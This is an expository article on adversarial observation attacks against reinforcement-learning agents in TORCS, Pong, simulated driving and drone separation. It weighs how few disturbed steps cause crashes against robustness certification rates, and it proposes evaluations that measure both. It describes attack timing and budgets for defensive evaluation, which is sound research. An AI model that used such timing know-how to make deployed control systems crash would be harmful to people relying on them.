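In TORCS, Lin and colleagues' timing rule had to disturb about 80 of 400 steps to do as much damage as disturbing one well-chosen step. The Atari counts seem to apply to a single ball, not a whole game. In Pong, for example, the timing rule disturbed six steps, or 9% of the total, which implies runs of about 67 steps. To win a game of Pong, the adversary would have to repeat the two-step attack 21 times.

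Sun and colleagues state no perturbation budget, and their method finds an error that forces whichever action the adversary wants. Their results therefore measure how much harm a wrong action does at a given step, whereas certification concerns whether an error within a given budget can cause a wrong action at all.

### What a rate above 99% can leave out

An agent with even one decisive step is like the earlier level-crossing agent, which could crash because of a single uncertified state. With one uncertified state in a 400-step drive, an agent would have a certification rate of 0.9975.

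Attacks that need several steps can succeed at equally high certification rates, because only the first disturbed state has to be on the clean trajectory. A two-step attack on a 67-step Pong rally therefore needs only one uncertified clean state, which leaves a certification rate of 66/67, or 0.985.

The agents in these experiments probably had low certification rates. Lin and colleagues used standard DQN and A3C agents, and Oikarinen and colleagues measured a rate of zero for agents of both kinds in Pong. The experiments show that some tasks have a few decisive steps, but not that a highly certified agent is vulnerable at those steps.

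In TORCS, the critical steps were mostly close to a corner, between steps 105 and 135. The agent's preference between actions was strong earlier, on a straight stretch from step 65 to step 95, so the timing rule wasted many disturbances on steps that were not critical.

The same mismatch could affect certificates, which tend to be stronger where the agent has a clear preference. In Pong, the agent's preference is clearest when it has to hit the ball, which fits the rise in certified radius that Wu and colleagues saw there. In TORCS, certificates might be strong on the straight and weak at the corner. This is a guess, because the timing rule compares the best action with the worst, while a certificate depends on how the best action compares with the runner-up.

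### Collisions after a few disturbed steps

In more recent experiments, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026, *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*) simulated a car turning left across traffic. An episode lasts at most 30 steps, and the adversary can disturb at most five of them. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a collision, for different limits on the error in each component of the observation.

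| Agent | No attack | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with PPO, a standard algorithm | 0% | 82.2% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Trained against attacks at every step (DARRL) | 18.3% | 51.8% | 57.8% | 65.2% |
| Trained against attacks at a few steps (Wei and colleagues) | 0% | 3.7% | 4.4% | 38.7% |

Without an attack, the agent in the last row also drives more slowly than the PPO agent, averaging 11.0 metres per second rather than 13.0. The slower agent's training penalises changes in behaviour only at the steps the adversary disturbs, so, as with WocaR, a certification rate could undervalue the agent.

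The number of steps an adversary needs also depends on the task. In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) attacked PPO agents on two tasks, turning left and merging from a slip road, again with at most 30 steps per episode.

| Task | Largest error | Collisions with at most 4 disturbed steps | Collisions with at most 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.05 | 51% | 67% |
| Left turn | 0.10 | 69% | 83% |
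| Merging | 0.05 | 16% | 53% |
| Merging | 0.10 | 8% | 46% |

In merging, there were fewer collisions when larger errors were allowed. An adversary allowed errors of 0.10 can also use smaller ones, so the strongest attack cannot get weaker as the limit rises. Either the drop is due to chance or the attack used was far from the strongest. If the attack was far from the strongest, the worst case for merging is higher than these figures.

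Neither driving study reports certificates. In both, the action is a continuous acceleration, so computing a certification rate would first require setting a limit on how much the acceleration may change.

### Choosing a safe action instead of an unchanged one

Everett and colleagues argue that labelling a decision as sensitive to errors is of limited use to an agent, which still has to act. Their method, CARRL, therefore takes the action with the highest lower bound on its value, and doesn't require the action to stay the same. (Wei and colleagues' training method has the same name but is unrelated.)

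It also certifies how much this choice can cost. Compared with the best action for the true state, the loss in value is at most

(highest upper bound of any action) − (lower bound of the chosen action).

If these bounds are 0.9 and 0.6, the chosen action is at most 0.3 worse than the best one. The guarantee assumes that the network's value estimates are correct.

Everett and colleagues tested CARRL on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting another moving agent. The robot travels at one metre per second and chooses among 11 changes of heading, up to 30 degrees either way. The other agent heads straight for its own goal without giving way. The adversary can disturb only the robot's observation of the other agent's position. Each result averages 100 trials over five random seeds.

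Everett and colleagues show the number of collisions only in plots. The ordinary DQN agent collides more often as the errors grow, while CARRL collides less often as it allows for larger errors. But too much caution also causes failures. The reward rises until the allowance for error reaches about 0.1 and drops sharply above about 0.2. In an undisturbed demonstration, an agent with an allowance of 2.0 ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal, a failure that an evaluator who counts only collisions would record as a success.

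In CartPole, where an episode ends early if the pole falls, an attack cut the ordinary agent's average episode from 200 steps to 105, and CARRL restored it to 200.

The paper does not report how often actions were provably unchanged, and it does not compare the certified loss with the steps that led to collisions. Its figure of more than 99% is the share of steps at which CARRL chose the same action as a slower version with tighter bounds, not a certification rate.

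### Near misses between drones

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) studies small delivery drones that rely on satellite positioning. In each simulated episode, about 65 drones fly crossing and merging routes, and every second each drone slows down, holds its speed or speeds up. A near miss occurs when two drones come within 100 metres. An adversary makes drones appear farther apart than they are, with errors of up to 60 metres per coordinate and 2 metres per second in speed at the highest level of degradation.

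Zongo and Wei compared two safety filters on a policy trained with accurate positions. Both calculate the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the observations. The observation filter gives this situation to the policy as its input. The action filter leaves the input alone but overrides any action that fails a safety test based on the distance and closing speed predicted for one second later.

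The observation filter worked much better. The table shows near misses per episode, averaged over 100 episodes at each degradation level, with the filter assuming a level of 0.7.

| Actual degradation | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels reported | 0.24 | 0.02 |

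With accurate positions, the figures correspond to about two near misses without the filter and eight with it. This is only weak evidence that the filter does harm, because if near misses are independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. The improvements at the other levels are too large to be due to chance.

Zongo and Wei computed no certificates, but their results imply that the policy could not be certified at some steps. At an assumed level of 0.7, the observation filter shifts each drone's position by up to 42 metres per coordinate. If the policy had been certified against shifts of that size at every step, the filter would not have changed its behaviour. But the filter prevented near misses, so it must have changed the policy's behaviour at some steps. In this case, the sensitivity that rules out a certificate also lets the policy respond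 to a warning.

The action filter made no measurable difference to near misses, even though its most cautious setting overrode the policy on nearly 100% of decisions when degradation was low. However, near misses were too rare at low degradation to detect a small effect. An action that passed the safety test was available at almost every decision, yet near misses continued. Zongo and Wei attribute this to the test looking only one step ahead, while the policy has learned to resolve conflicts over many steps.

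### Measuring both at the same step

An evaluator needs both selected-step experiments and certification rates. Suppose a drive has 400 steps, and changing the agent's action causes a crash at 31 steps near a corner but does no harm at the others. Two agents follow this route, and each is certified at 396 of the 400 states.

| Type of step | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Certified, and a changed action would cause a crash | 31 | 27 |
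| Certified, and a changed action would be harmless | 365 | 369 |
| Uncertified, and a changed action would cause a crash | 0 | 4 |
| Uncertified, and a changed action would be harmless | 4 | 0 |

Both agents have a certification rate of 0.99, and forcing wrong actions would reveal the same 31 dangerous steps for both. But no single disturbance within the budget can crash the first agent, while the second may be open to attack at four steps. If the four uncertified steps were scattered at random, at least one would fall among the 31 dangerous steps with a probability of 28%.

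No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have recorded certificates and the consequences of changed actions at the same steps. The closest is perhaps *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which tracks how far an agent's actions shift at each step under attack. It reports that shifts with no immediate effect can add up over an episode, and that its own agent's behaviour stayed almost unchanged for the first 14 steps. It measured these shifts under particular attacks, so a different attack could cause larger ones.

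Other recent work certifies agents or measures their failures over whole episodes. *CAMP in the Odyssey* reports certified returns and attacks its agents in complete games. *CORE-RL* tests whether a policy's failure rate stays below 5% under nine combinations of bounded errors in observations and actions, but it treats the policy as a black box, so it cannot certify individual states. A September 2026 review of certification methods by Li and colleagues describes guarantees for single actions and for total reward, but no experiment that checks which uncertified steps cause failures.

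Sun and colleagues have already done half of such an experiment. For one TORCS drive, they tried 200 steering angles at each step in the simulator and recorded which ones led to a crash. An evaluator could add a bound on how far an error within the budget can change the steering angle. Suppose steering runs from −1 to 1, the agent steers at 0.10, and any angle above 0.40 causes a crash. If the bound limits the angle to between 0.05 and 0.15, the step is safe from a single disturbance even though the action can change. If the bound allows angles up to 0.50, the step may be dangerous, and the evaluator can search for an error within the budget that causes a crash.

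For a 400-step drive, this takes 400 bounds and 80,000 short simulations. TASC returns one safe budget for each starting state, so it does not show which steps are dangerous. In games like Pong, where it takes two wrong moves to miss the ball, the evaluator would have to change actions at two consecutive steps and calculate the second bound on the attacked trajectory.
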